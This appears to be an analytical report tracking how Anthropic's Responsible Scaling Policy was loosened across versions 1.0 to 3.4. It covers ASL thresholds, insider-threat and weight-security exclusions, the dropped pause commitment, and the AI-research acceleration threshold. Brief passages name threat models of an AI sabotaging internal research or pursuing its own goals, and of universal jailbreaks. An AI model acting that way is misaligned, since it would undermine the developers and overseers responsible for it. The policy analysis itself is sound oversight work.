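Version 2.1 has no such commitment. Its closest requirement is to add any further thresholds that the new protections could not handle, which Anthropic must do "in parallel with" upgrading a model's protections. The deadline has therefore moved from before training to the time of the upgrade.

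On its policy page, Anthropic announced the new commitment to re-evaluate its thresholds but did not mention the old promise. In the changelog, it wrote that it had "decided not to maintain" that promise and explained why. The change was therefore on record, but someone who read only the policy page would not have known that Anthropic had dropped a promise.

Version 2.1 took effect on 31 March 2025. Anthropic released its next model, Claude Opus 4, 52 days later, on 22 May. It was the company's first model released under ASL-3 protections. The old promise would have applied to such a model, so Anthropic dropped it shortly before it would have had to keep it. The timing does not prove that Anthropic did so because of the release.

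Version 2.0 came between the two texts. A company can drop a promise in one version and not record the removal until the next, so it is safest to compare each version with the one immediately before it.

### Who does this from outside

A few organisations already do this work. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns on the conduct of AI companies, runs Watchtower, a public tracker of changes to their policies. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, maintains a collection of companies' published safety policies. METR is well informed about these documents but not entirely detached from them. Anthropic credits it with introducing the idea of a responsible scaling policy, and under its earlier name, ARC Evals, it gave Anthropic substantial advice on version 1.0.

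The main burden of tracking these policies is reading time. A program can detect that a company has posted a new file, but a person still has to decide whether "a large number of employees" is a weaker promise than "regular-clearance staff". Anthropic issued version 3.0 and four amendments within 134 days in 2026, and version 3.4 is 21 pages long. A group that tracks several companies has to repeat the work for each one and check the companion documents too.

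Much of this work duplicates what the company has already done. Its staff need to know what they changed to write the changelog, and they can make a redline with a word processor in a few minutes. When they don't publish one, every outside reader who wants one has to make it themselves.

Trackers also depend on the company to post the text. Watchtower and METR could not have compared Anthropic's new reporting policy with the old one until 24 March, more than three weeks after employees received the new one.

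## Anthropic's revisions of 2024 and 2025

Anthropic revised its safety policy three times between October 2024 and May 2025. A comparison of the texts found 19 changes that loosened the policy. Anthropic announced two of them, logged another seven and did not log the remaining ten.

Rows marked "2.0 or 2.1" come from comparing version 1.0 with version 2.1, so the changes could date from either revision. They appear in neither changelog entry. The total is only a rough guide, since some changes are small and another reader might split or merge a few.

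| Version | What Anthropic no longer had to do | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | Test models every three months after training (the interval became six) | Announced |
| 2.0 | Decide with pre-specified tests whether a model needs ASL-3 | Logged |
| 2.0 | Keep a sixfold safety buffer below the danger level | Logged |
| 2.0 | Count what a model could do after extra training worth up to 1% of its cost | Logged |
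| 2.0 | Apply ASL-3 to a model with early signs of self-replication | Logged |
| 2.0 | Watch for attempts to copy ASL-2 models through mass queries | Logged |
| 2.0 | Have experts try to misuse an ASL-3 model before staff or trusted users get it | Logged |
| 2.0 | Apply ASL-3 to a model that substantially raises the risk of a catastrophic cyberattack | Unlogged |
| 2.0 or 2.1 | Make stealing an ASL-3 model expensive for states that target Anthropic | Unlogged |
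| 2.0 or 2.1 | Keep records of ASL-3 use for at least 30 days | Unlogged |
| 2.0 or 2.1 | Exchange information on incidents and vulnerabilities with other AI developers | Unlogged |
| 2.0 or 2.1 | Manage its finances so that it could support a pause | Unlogged |
| 2.0 or 2.1 | Report to the Long-Term Benefit Trust every quarter | Unlogged |
| 2.0 or 2.1 | Bind distribution partners by contract to similar safety measures | Unlogged |
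| 2.0 or 2.1 | Keep its protections in place when a rival's model poses the same danger | Unlogged |
| 2.0 or 2.1 | Stop supplying new customers with a model whose abilities it had underestimated | Unlogged |
| 2.1 | Define ASL-4 tests before training an ASL-3 model | Logged |
| 2.1 | Update its list of thresholds when a model reaches a checkpoint for autonomy | Unlogged |
| 2.2 | Protect an ASL-3 model's weights from employees with access to the systems that process them | Announced |

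### What Anthropic recorded about version 2.0

The changelog entry for version 2.0 has eleven headings, and several describe additions. Anthropic introduced a threshold for AI that could automate or greatly speed up AI research. It also began to require two kinds of written report, one on what a model can do and one on whether the protections are good enough. Another heading says that "ASL", which had referred to both models and sets of protections, now referred only to sets of protections.

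Other headings list three numerical rules for testing that no longer apply. Anthropic announced on its policy page that it had extended the first, the three-month testing interval, to six months, and admitted that it had finished its latest round of tests three days late. Its news post about version 2.0 mentioned the delay but not the longer interval.

The second number was the sixfold buffer, the gap in effective compute between the point where a test should trigger and the point where a model would be dangerous. Anthropic dropped it because the science of testing could not yet support confident predictions about how large the buffer should be. Staff instead make informal forecasts of how much further training will improve a model's results. On the policy page, Anthropic conceded that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, and said it had updated the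 policy "to note this situation". A reader would not have learned from that wording that the figure was gone.

The new six-month testing interval would not have fitted easily within the old sixfold buffer. In version 2.1, Anthropic informally estimated that improvements made after training are worth a threefold increase in compute each year. At that rate, they multiply a model's effective compute by about 1.3 in three months and 1.7 in six. Combined with the fourfold growth that Anthropic allowed between tests, the total increase is about 5.3-fold for the old three-month interval, which is within the buffer, and 6.9-fold for the new one, which exceeds it. This rough calculation suggests that the two changes were connected, because testing every six months would have required a larger buffer if Anthropic had not removed it.

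The third number concerned elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full abilities during a test. Under version 1.0, Anthropic had to treat a model as ASL-3 if it could do something dangerous after extra training worth less than 1% of its original training cost. Since version 2.0, its tests have had to match the effort Anthropic expects from a realistic attacker. That could be more or less than 1%, so the new rule isn't necessarily weaker. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's spending against its private estimate of an attacker's effort, as they could in principle against a fixed percentage.

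Anthropic also turned its threshold for self-replication into a "checkpoint". Version 1.0 had based this threshold on tasks that would each take a skilled person two to eight hours, such as writing a program that spreads copies of an AI agent across badly secured computers. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and passing half the tasks triggered ASL-3. This rule was cautious, because a model that succeeds at a task only 10% of the time has about a 65% chance of passing it.

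Under version 2.0, a model that can do a wide range of such tasks triggers further testing and a progress update. Anthropic also "aims" to have ASL-3 security in place, or nearly in place, by then. It explained in the changelog that it had chosen the old threshold while still working out what the threats were, and that it no longer believed these abilities called for ASL-3. That may be right, but the entry gives no evidence for it.

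Two headings begin with the word "Clarified", but the text below each describes a loosening, which a reader who skimmed only the headings would have missed. Under one, Anthropic removed its commitment to guard ASL-2 models against distillation, in which someone trains a copycat model on another model's answers. Under the other, it stopped requiring experts to try to misuse an ASL-3 model before its own staff or sufficiently trusted users could use it, and required access controls and monitoring instead. Both changes are defensible, and Anthropic described them plainly enough to count as logged.

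### From fixed tests to judgement

Critics of version 2.0 cared more about what replaced the numbers than about any single number. In the first policy, the "if" in an if-then commitment was at least meant to depend on a test result. One critic argued that it now depended on the personal judgement of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its Responsible Scaling Officer, Jared Kaplan, and that a chief executive has strong commercial reasons to release a model. The same critic asked why a year of experience had led to more flexibility rather than firmer rules.

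Another reader replied that the old policy had not fully specified its tests either, and pointed out that the two executives could only accept or reject a case that staff had already made for a model's safety. The critic withdrew both points, but still thought the new triggers were less objective.

The critic may have conceded too much on the first point. Anthropic had published five sample tasks for autonomy with detailed pass criteria, although it called them placeholders, so version 2.0 removed a fairly concrete trigger for that danger. There was no public trigger to remove for biological weapons, because Anthropic had published no tests for them.

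Anthropic argued that tests written in advance can miss new risks, or can trigger long before a model is dangerous. Its own record of the first year gives this some support. Anthropic listed four ways in which it had fallen short of the old policy: the late tests, the missing buffer, a change to the autonomy tasks without an update to the policy, and the omission of some basic elicitation techniques. It relaxed or removed the rule in the first three cases and began tracking the gaps in the fourth. Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of its own compliance. A sceptic could cite the same record, though, since outsiders can't easily tell whether the rules a company breaks and then loosens were bad or just inconvenient.

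Version 2.0 also made the policy stricter in one important way by shifting the burden of proof. Before, a model stayed at ASL-2 until it triggered a test. Since then, Anthropic has had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless staff can show that it is far enough below. This approach relied on judgement, and its first big test came in May 2025. Obsolete reported that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stronger ASL-3 protections as a precaution, because it could not clearly rule out that the model needed them.

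### Commitments that disappeared without an entry

Version 1.0 ended its main rules with eight "procedural commitments". Anthropic kept or strengthened several of these, for example by adding protection from retaliation for employees who report violations. The last section of the changelog entry for version 2.0 describes "a number of changes" to the list, but its examples are all additions, and it does not mention three losses.

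In 2023 Anthropic promised to manage its "plans and finances to support a pause in model training", or a long delay before release. By version 2.1, it promised only to develop procedures for pausing and to prepare staff for the possibility. Procedures are useful, but they don't cover the cost of idle computers or replace revenue from a delayed product, and a company that has not budgeted for a pause will find it harder to decide on one.

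The second concerns the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Under version 1.0, the Responsible Scaling Officer had to report every quarter to the board and the trust on how the policy was working, "explicitly noting any deficiencies". In version 2.1, the officer reports violations to the board alone. Anthropic still sends the trust its reports on models and protections before a release, but the trustees no longer have a right to regular reports on problems with the policy on which they advise.

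The third concerns companies that distribute Anthropic's models. Anthropic had said its contracts must bind them to the same or similar safety measures. In version 2.1, the officer reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, and for ASL-3 models Anthropic must document how it will meet the standard on a partner's systems. This may have much the same effect in practice, but the policy no longer requires the contracts to include those measures.

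Larger changes lay outside the procedural list. In version 1.0, a model that substantially raised the risk of deliberate catastrophe needed ASL-3, regardless of the weapon, and the experts testing it for misuse had to cover cyberattacks as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In version 2.0, Anthropic moved cyberattacks to a list of abilities that it would study further. No level of hacking ability automatically triggered ASL-3 any more, and Anthropic could test for hacking ability before or after release. Anthropic explained in the policy that the right threshold was unclear and that the same skills can help defenders, but no changelog heading mentions the move.

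Anthropic also narrowed the range of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Version 1.0 required security good enough that even states could not steal a model "without significant expense". In version 2.1, Anthropic excluded state programmes that specifically target the company from the standard, on the grounds that further testing should confirm that the model would not help them much. In the changelog entry for version 2.0, Anthropic wrote that it had "clarified which actors are in and out of scope", but readers could not tell from this that targeted attacks by states were now excluded.

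Anthropic dropped several specific safeguards in the same way. It had promised to keep records of prompts to an ASL-3 model and the model's responses for at least 30 days, and to exchange information about vulnerabilities and incidents with other AI developers. Version 2.1 requires "any necessary retention" of logs and does not mention the exchange. In the changelog, Anthropic explained that it now set goals for its safeguards instead of prescribing details, but it did not list the details it had removed.

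Anthropic's position on rivals changed more fundamentally. In 2023 it refused to treat a rival's dangerous model as an excuse for its own, for fear of a "race to the bottom". The emergency footnote in version 2.1 allowed that excuse, on the grounds that Anthropic's own contribution to the danger would then be small. Anthropic did not log this change, though it deserved an entry more than the other unlogged changes did.

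Anthropic also changed what it must do if it discovers that a model already on sale is more dangerous than its tests had shown. Version 1.0 required it to stop supplying new customers and, in an emergency, to carry out a detailed post-mortem and change the policy. Version 2.1 lets it keep the model on the market with interim measures, as long as they give the same level of assurance as ASL-3. A reader of version 2.0 noticed that such measures could last indefinitely. If interim measures are not enough, Anthropic must now withdraw the model, or delete its weights if the problem is security. Under the first policy, Anthropic would have decided at the time whether to delete them.

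Anthropic's changelog also left out changes that reflect well on the company. By version 2.1, Anthropic had promised to notify the US government when a model needed more than ASL-2, to commission an outside review of its compliance about once a year, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to silence safety concerns. None of these promises was in version 1.0, and neither changelog entry mentions them. A company trying to look good would have listed them, so the omissions more likely happened because someone summarized a large rewrite without checking it line by line against the old text than because Anthropic was hiding something. Either way, outsiders can't rely on the changelog to find a lost commitment.

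### Version 2.1 and the dropped promise on ASL-4

The best-known dispute over these revisions was about Anthropic dropping its promise to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model. Anthropic recorded this change, but only in the changelog.

Part of the dispute was about what "define ASL-4" meant. In version 1.0, Anthropic promised a definition of ASL-4 abilities and tests that would give warning of them. A footnote added that a term like "ASL-4" refers primarily to a set of safety measures, which suggests that Anthropic had to define those measures too. However, the policy's summary table lists only the abilities and the tests as due before training.

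| Part of ASL-4 | Promised before training an ASL-3 model? | In the policy when Claude Opus 4 was released? |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities | Yes | Yes, as new thresholds |
| Warning-sign tests | Yes | No |
| Protections | Unclear | Only in outline |

Anthropic set its new, higher threshold for weapons at a model that could help a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists perform at roughly the level of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. It expected such a model to need ASL-4 protections, which it planned to describe in a future update.

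Obsolete published its article on 22 May 2025, the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. It accused Anthropic of releasing a model the company considered risky without meeting requirements it had promised to meet. It also said that the policy then in force did not publicly define ASL-4. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had changed how the levels worked.

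That reply does not quite match the changelog, whose March 2025 entry records Anthropic's decision to drop the promise. In the summary of version 2.0, Anthropic had written that it was "currently working on defining" any further thresholds that would require ASL-4. A reader in October 2024 could reasonably have taken this to mean that the work promised in 2023 was under way.

After publication, Anthropic told Obsolete that the policy did contain thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete added this response and clarified that a redline linked from Anthropic's website covered the change, but it maintained its main point that the policy still lacked the detailed warning-sign tests. The clarification about the redline shows how hard the record was to follow. Anthropic lists a redline for version 2.2 but none for version 2.1, which dropped the promise. Obsolete presumably meant the version 2.2 redline, since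 that version reprints the earlier changelog entry. Obsolete understated its case in one respect. It described the old promise as a condition for releasing an ASL-3 model, but the deadline had been earlier, before training.

Mikhail Samin, a critic of the company, went further, accusing Anthropic of quietly walking back the commitment less than two months before it would have applied. He also urged people not to work there on making AI more capable. Anthropic replied that the accusation was false. It pointed to the new thresholds and said it had tested Claude Opus 4 against them before release and found that the model did not need ASL-4. Samin then apologised and retracted the accusation, saying he had looked for ASL-4 only in the policy's table of contents and had trusted Obsolete's reporting.

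Samin was wrong that ASL-4 had no definition, but he was right that the website described the new commitment and left out the old one. Anthropic's reply also did not make clear whether it would have met the original deadline. Tests evidently existed by the time of release, but version 1.0 required them before Anthropic continued training a model that had triggered the ASL-3 tests.

The old deadline gave Anthropic time to prepare, because it had to work out what the next level of danger looked like while it was still building a model at the level below. Version 2.1 requires Anthropic to describe the protections for each threshold as soon as feasible, and at the latest before training or deploying a model that reaches it. In 2023 Anthropic had predicted that adequate ASL-4 security would probably need new research and "multiple years of advance planning". If that was right, a description written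 just before training would come far too late to be useful.

Anthropic's reason for the change was that dangerous abilities do not develop in neat levels. That is a better reason for dropping the levels than for dropping the tests. Anthropic could have promised to write warning-sign tests for the next threshold in each area before training a model that crossed the current one. This would have avoided the artificial levels while still preparing the tests early.

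Two smaller changes in version 2.1 drew less attention. Anthropic removed its version 2.0 promise to update its list of thresholds when a model reached the autonomy checkpoint, and did not mention the removal on the website or in the changelog. It also split the AI research threshold in two. Previously it had required at least ASL-3 security for the whole threshold, and expected to need security that could withstand attacks by states. Now it required at least ASL-4 security for the upper part, which was a tightening, and only ASL-3 security for the lower part. The table omits the loss of the earlier wording about states because that wording was an expectation and not a commitment, but people who had relied on it still lost an assurance.

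### Version 2.2 and the insiders

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic changed one footnote in the ASL-3 security standard. The footnote concerns insiders, meaning employees or others inside the company who might steal a model's weights or help someone else do so.

Anthropic had been narrowing its commitment on insider threats since version 1.0. That version required "multi-party controls" at ASL-3, so that no one could take certain actions alone, and made no exception for any kind of insider. In version 2.1, Anthropic promised to reduce "most insider risk" but excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. In version 2.2, it promised controls only against "basic" insider risk and excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider compromised by a state.

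The word "sophisticated" is misleading here. Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider as one who has standing access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. The definition does not mention skill, training or backing, so an ordinary engineer with access counts as sophisticated. Employees without such access count as basic, however skilled they are. In effect, ASL-3 no longer had to protect the weights against the employees best placed to steal them.

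Anthropic announced the change on its policy page and called it "a minor revision". The notice named the two excluded groups but did not explain that insiders counted as sophisticated because of their access. Someone who read only the notice would probably have taken sophisticated insiders to mean spies. The change still counts as announced, because the notice made clear that the standard now excluded more people, but only the footnote showed its full extent.

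The part about states was also a smaller change than it appeared, because the main text of version 2.1 already excluded state programmes that target the company through "insider compromise". The bigger change concerned insiders acting for themselves, for criminals or for a rival company. It left a gap in the policy, since Anthropic still listed corporate espionage teams among the attackers that ASL-3 must stop. If such a team bribes an engineer who has access, the main text appears to cover the attack, but the footnote appears to exclude it.

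Anthropic gave a separate reason for each danger that required ASL-3 security. For CBRN weapons, it worried about many people getting access to a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past a model's safeguards on many kinds of question, than through theft. Few employees could steal a model, so they added little to the risk. For AI research, the danger was that an AI system might sabotage work inside the company, which could happen without anyone stealing the weights.

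The second reason is fairly convincing. The first depends on the assumption that a catastrophe needs many users. But in 2023 Anthropic wrote that if "a malicious or careless actor" obtained and deployed a stolen ASL-3 model, there would be a significant risk of catastrophe through misuse. A single theft can also give many people the model if the thief publishes the weights, and no one can recall the copies, whereas a company can patch a jailbreak. Still, guarding against trusted staff is expensive and slows their work, and Anthropic may have been right to address jailbreaks first.

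The objection to the timing is that Anthropic eased the standard just before it had to meet it. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had to decide that the company's security was good enough. Under the March wording, they would have had to be satisfied that it reduced most insider risk. If it did not, Anthropic would have had to adopt interim measures with the same level of assurance or hold the model back.

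Preparation for the first real ASL-3 decision could innocently explain the timing of the change, because the security team would have had to work out what a vague phrase like "most insider risk" required and would have found that it needed a definition. It does not explain why the change narrowed the commitment, since Anthropic could have defined the phrase without excluding everyone who had access. Anthropic could also have answered the objection directly by stating whether its security already met the March wording, but it did not do so in the website notice or the changelog.

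## Anthropic's 2026 rewrite and its amendments

As late as version 2.2, Anthropic described its policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protections. Nine months later, on 24 February 2026, it withdrew that commitment. Version 3.0 still has capability thresholds, but it now presents the strictest protections for each one as recommendations to the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

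### What Anthropic gave up

The core of version 3.0 is a table that lists, for each threshold, what Anthropic plans to do and what every leading developer should do. Anthropic gave up roughly the measures that appear in the second list but not the first.

In 2025 Anthropic expected that a model able to help an expert team create a new biological weapon would need ASL-4 protections. In version 3.0 it plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider set of uses, and to advise policymakers on the most worrying routes to a weapon. It recommends that the industry go further and make a strong argument that attackers would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe with such a weapon, whether they used the model or stole it. That would probably take security near level 4 on a scale from RAND, a research organisation, meaning it could stop most operations by leading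 state hackers. Version 2.2 required a model without adequate protections to wait, but under version 3.0 Anthropic may go ahead.

Some firm duties remain. Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 measures, whatever its rivals do. It also promises to delay development and release in two situations, both limited to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for speeding up AI research:

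- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It must then delay until its own protections are as good as theirs.

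In the most likely case, which falls between these two, several companies are close together and at least one has weak or unknown protections. Anthropic has no duty to delay in that case, or when a model crosses only a weapons threshold. It also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation exists.

Anthropic also changed its standard for going ahead. It used to ask whether its protections kept risk below an acceptable level. It now explains in each Risk Report whether the benefits to the world justify the risks, so it can find a high risk and still proceed. If it relies partly on the argument that rivals already pose a similar danger, it must also describe those rivals' protections and its own efforts to warn the public.

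### What Anthropic added

Most of the new duties require Anthropic to publish information. It must issue a Risk Report every three to six months with its test results, protections and reasoning about the overall risk. It must also maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals and report whether it meets them.

The roadmap seems to have had some effect. By 2 April, Anthropic had met its goal of launching unconventional security research projects and replaced it with more detailed goals. According to Anthropic's archive of past goals, it also used an automated system to meet its goal on finding jailbreaks almost three months early. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported that in October Anthropic added a plan for a policy framework on the pace of AI development, due by 15 January 2027. However, Anthropic sets these goals, grades itself on them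 and can change them.

Outside review is a tougher check, but Anthropic promised little of it. The company must get a full review only when a report covers a highly capable model and redactions would prevent readers of the public copy from judging its conclusions. Anthropic went beyond this minimum with its first Risk Report, in February 2026, by giving METR non-public material for a review of the section on automated research. METR wrote in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the section did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR (2026) posted its findings on 8 May and expected Anthropic to change the public report in response.

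A published disagreement like this is valuable to outsiders, who otherwise have only the company's word. But it came more than two months after the report, and the policy does not require Anthropic to hold back a model during a review or after an unfavorable one.

### Where a reader could learn of the change

Anthropic's two-sentence changelog entry for version 3.0 does not mention that any commitment was removed. The notice Anthropic posted on its policy page the same day linked to the company's reasoning but mentioned only two additions, the roadmaps and the Risk Reports. A reader who did not follow the link would not have learned that Anthropic had removed the pause commitment, and might have thought the policy had become stricter.

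The reasons appeared elsewhere, in the linked announcement, a press interview and a long post by Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who worked on the rewrite. Anthropic also gave them in the policy's introduction, where it explained that it had previously promised to keep its own models' risks acceptable "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". It also explained why it now separated its own plans from its recommendations to the industry.

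Readers who knew the old policy would have understood this at once, but newcomers would have had to work out the practical consequence, because the introduction has no sentence as plain as "we no longer promise to pause".

Anthropic defended the decision publicly and at length, so it was evidently not hiding it. But interviews and posts get harder to find over time, while the changelog is a permanent record attached to every later version of the policy. Anthropic's entry there for the largest loosening in the policy's history leaves out what readers lost, which one more sentence could have explained.

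### The argument over loosening in the open

Karnofsky defended the rewrite partly on the grounds of incentives. Under the old text, a finding that a model had crossed a threshold could stop its training or release, so staff were under pressure to declare dangerous capabilities absent. He argued that they can describe the danger more honestly if such a finding doesn't automatically stop anything.

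Events just before the rewrite fit this account. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two thresholds for AI research. Anthropic admitted that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". A company making such subjective assessments of its own model has an obvious motive to resolve doubts in its own favour.

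But the old text did not always have this effect. In May 2025, Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. They were ready by then, which made it easier to be cautious. The pressure Karnofsky described is probably strongest when the protections do not exist yet, and Anthropic faced that prospect at the higher thresholds.

The optimism continued after the rewrite. Anthropic wrote its February Risk Report for the new policy, under which a bad finding would not automatically trigger a pause, but METR still found the report's reassuring conclusion poorly supported. Staff may have other reasons to prefer good news, such as concern about customers and regulators, or pride in their work.

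GovAI held that candour is better than commitments a company will not keep. This is right but incomplete. A government that relies on a company to pause, and learns during a crisis that it won't, is worse off than one that knew beforehand and could have passed a law.

Critics replied that a promise a company can revoke under pressure binds no one. The timing of the rewrite supports their argument. Anthropic feared having to pause while less careful rivals carried on, but acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise because it expected that keeping it would put the company at a disadvantage, and it could likewise withdraw its new duties to publish.

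Still, the critics' claim is too strong, because a revocable promise can shape conduct for years. Anthropic says one of the old policy's successes was that it forced the company to do difficult work, and the company did build the ASL-3 protections while the promise stood. But such a promise is least reliable when keeping it would require the most sacrifice, which is when a pause commitment is meant to apply.

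Candour is a reason to announce that a commitment is being loosened, but it doesn't determine how much to loosen it. Anthropic could have dropped only the open-ended pause and kept a duty to pause for a fixed period, say three months, to give governments and rivals time to respond. That would have addressed much of its worry about falling behind.

In November 2026, Anthropic voluntarily paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay in which the chief executive announced the pause, lists it among the company's voluntary actions. So Anthropic can still pause without a rule requiring it, but outsiders can no longer check such a pause against the policy. The 2023 text specified what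 Anthropic had to do before it could resume, while version 3.4 sets no conditions for ending a voluntary pause.

### Four amendments

Anthropic amended version 3.0 four times between April and July 2026. The table lists the main commitments it has loosened since the rewrite began. The right-hand column covers only the changelog and the notices on the policy page. "Topic only" means that Anthropic named the subject of the change but did not say what it no longer had to do.

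| Version | What Anthropic no longer had to do | Stated in the changelog or page notice? |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | Hold back a model until its protections were adequate, whatever rivals did | No |
| 3.0 | Have at least ASL-4 security for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research | No |
| 3.0 | Treat AI that can do entry-level research work as crossing a threshold | No |
| 3.1, probably | Have separate internal reviewers comment on Risk Reports | Topic only |
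| 3.3 or 3.4 | Publish an analysis when an unreleased model in internal use adds significant weapons risk | Topic only |
| 3.4 | Treat a doubling of the expected rate of AI progress as fast enough for the research threshold | Partly |
| 3.4 | Keep each Risk Report complete up to its publication date | Yes |
| 3.4 | Show the fully unredacted Risk Report to all regular-clearance staff | Yes |

On its website, Anthropic called the main edits in version 3.1 "minor updates", but in the changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes". The website also omitted a subject listed in the changelog, the use of internal feedback on Risk Reports. In version 3.0, "separate internal reviewers" had to comment on each report. By version 3.4, Anthropic only had to "solicit comprehensive internal feedback", which could come from the people who worked on the report.

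Version 3.2 mostly tightened the policy by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust more say over outside review. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, the trust had not used its new power to request a review by the time of the August Risk Report.

Anthropic's version 3.3 changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in two main ways, one making it easier to meet and the other harder. The old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" a team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The new one covers weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse, so a smaller catastrophe now counts. But the AI must also be able to substitute for one of the few hundred or so leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit, which requires considerably more than significant help. A model could meet either version without meeting the other,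 so the new threshold can't be called higher or lower in general.

Anthropic says the same amendment "refines" the rules on analysing individual models between Risk Reports. Under version 3.0, Anthropic had to publish a discussion within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use posed significant extra risk under any of the thresholds. In version 3.4, this requirement covers only misalignment and automated research. There is a fair argument for leaving weapons out, since outsiders cannot ask an unreleased model for help, although someone who stole the model could. Readers would not have guessed from the word "refines" that Anthropic had dropped part of the requirement.

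Anthropic was more open about version 3.4. It explained in the changelog that fewer people should see some especially sensitive material as the company grew. Only 200 employees are therefore now guaranteed the fully unredacted Risk Report, while other regular-clearance staff get a copy with minimal redactions. This affects outsiders because Anthropic relies on internal readers to object if the public version misleads. The policy does not specify who chooses the 200 or whether they must include people outside the teams that wrote the report.

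### The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

Anthropic has reworded its threshold for AI that automates or accelerates AI research four times since introducing it in version 2.0. Such AI could bring all the other dangers sooner than anyone had prepared for.

| Version | What crosses the threshold | Bar compared with the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | AI that can do an entry-level researcher's work, or that dramatically speeds up the growth of effective compute | New |
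| 2.1 (March 2025) | The same two abilities as separate thresholds; the upper one meant growth of about 1,000 times in a year | About the same |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Rose, because the lower threshold went |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | AI that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff, or a doubled rate of progress plausibly due to AI | Cannot be compared |
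| 3.4 (July 2026) | As in 3.1, but progress must also be double the fastest earlier pace and likely to speed up further | Rose |

In version 3.0, Anthropic dropped the lower threshold, for AI that can do an entry-level researcher's work. Two weeks earlier, it had said it was struggling to rule that threshold out. If a model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to make a case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals. Anthropic now covers that risk in its Risk Reports and has given it a separate threshold. But the first research trigger was now a doubling of the pace of progress, which is much further off than automating junior work.

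The upper threshold stayed about the same. If growth of 1,000 times in one year equals two ordinary years of progress, then ordinary growth is about 32 times a year, since 32 × 32 is roughly 1,000.

In version 3.1, Anthropic changed the baseline for the doubling from the fixed record of 2018–2024 to the rate of progress it would expect if AI contributed little to the research. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, which together make ninefold progress. Two years' worth of progress in one year would then be 9 × 9, or 81 times.

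Outsiders cannot tell whether the bar fell from 1,000, because Anthropic did not publish the baseline it really uses. The bar fell if that baseline is below 32-fold growth a year and rose if it is above 32. The figure of 81 is only an illustration. If it were the actual bar, the bar would have fallen, since 81-fold growth is about 15 months of progress at the older pace of 32 times a year, instead of 24.

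Version 3.1 also resolved an ambiguity in a way that makes the threshold harder to meet. Doubling researchers' productivity does not count unless overall progress also doubles, which may not happen because extra research effort can bring diminishing returns. Anthropic also added a second way to cross the threshold: models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. This addition can only make the threshold easier to cross, but the new test is far more demanding than the entry-level test that Anthropic had dropped in February.

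The July change is easier to judge. Progress now has to be double both the expected rate and the fastest rate that Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one, so if the expected rate were ninefold a year and the fastest earlier rate were twelvefold, the bar would rise from 81-fold to 144-fold. Anthropic also replaced a condition that the trend "could lead" to greater acceleration with one that it "seems likely to lead" to it. The changelog explains that Anthropic wanted to exclude cases where AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes, but it doesn't mention the second baseline, which readers need the redline to find.

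Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, a week before the date that the August Risk Report covers. Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic wrote in the private copy that exceeding 2 overall "seems plausible". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that copy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards "not yet".

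Anthropic announced in the prospectus for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the filing. On 26 October, Anthropic stated that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. On 2 November, it warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it declared the threshold met, on the basis of "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The policy's wording, including its definition of the threshold, had not changed since July. Anthropic relied on the part of the definition that lets it count a doubling it expects as well as one it has observed.

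Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The policy did not require one. Anthropic has to discuss its thresholds in the Risk Reports, which can be six months apart. Outsiders also had little evidence to check the decision against. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

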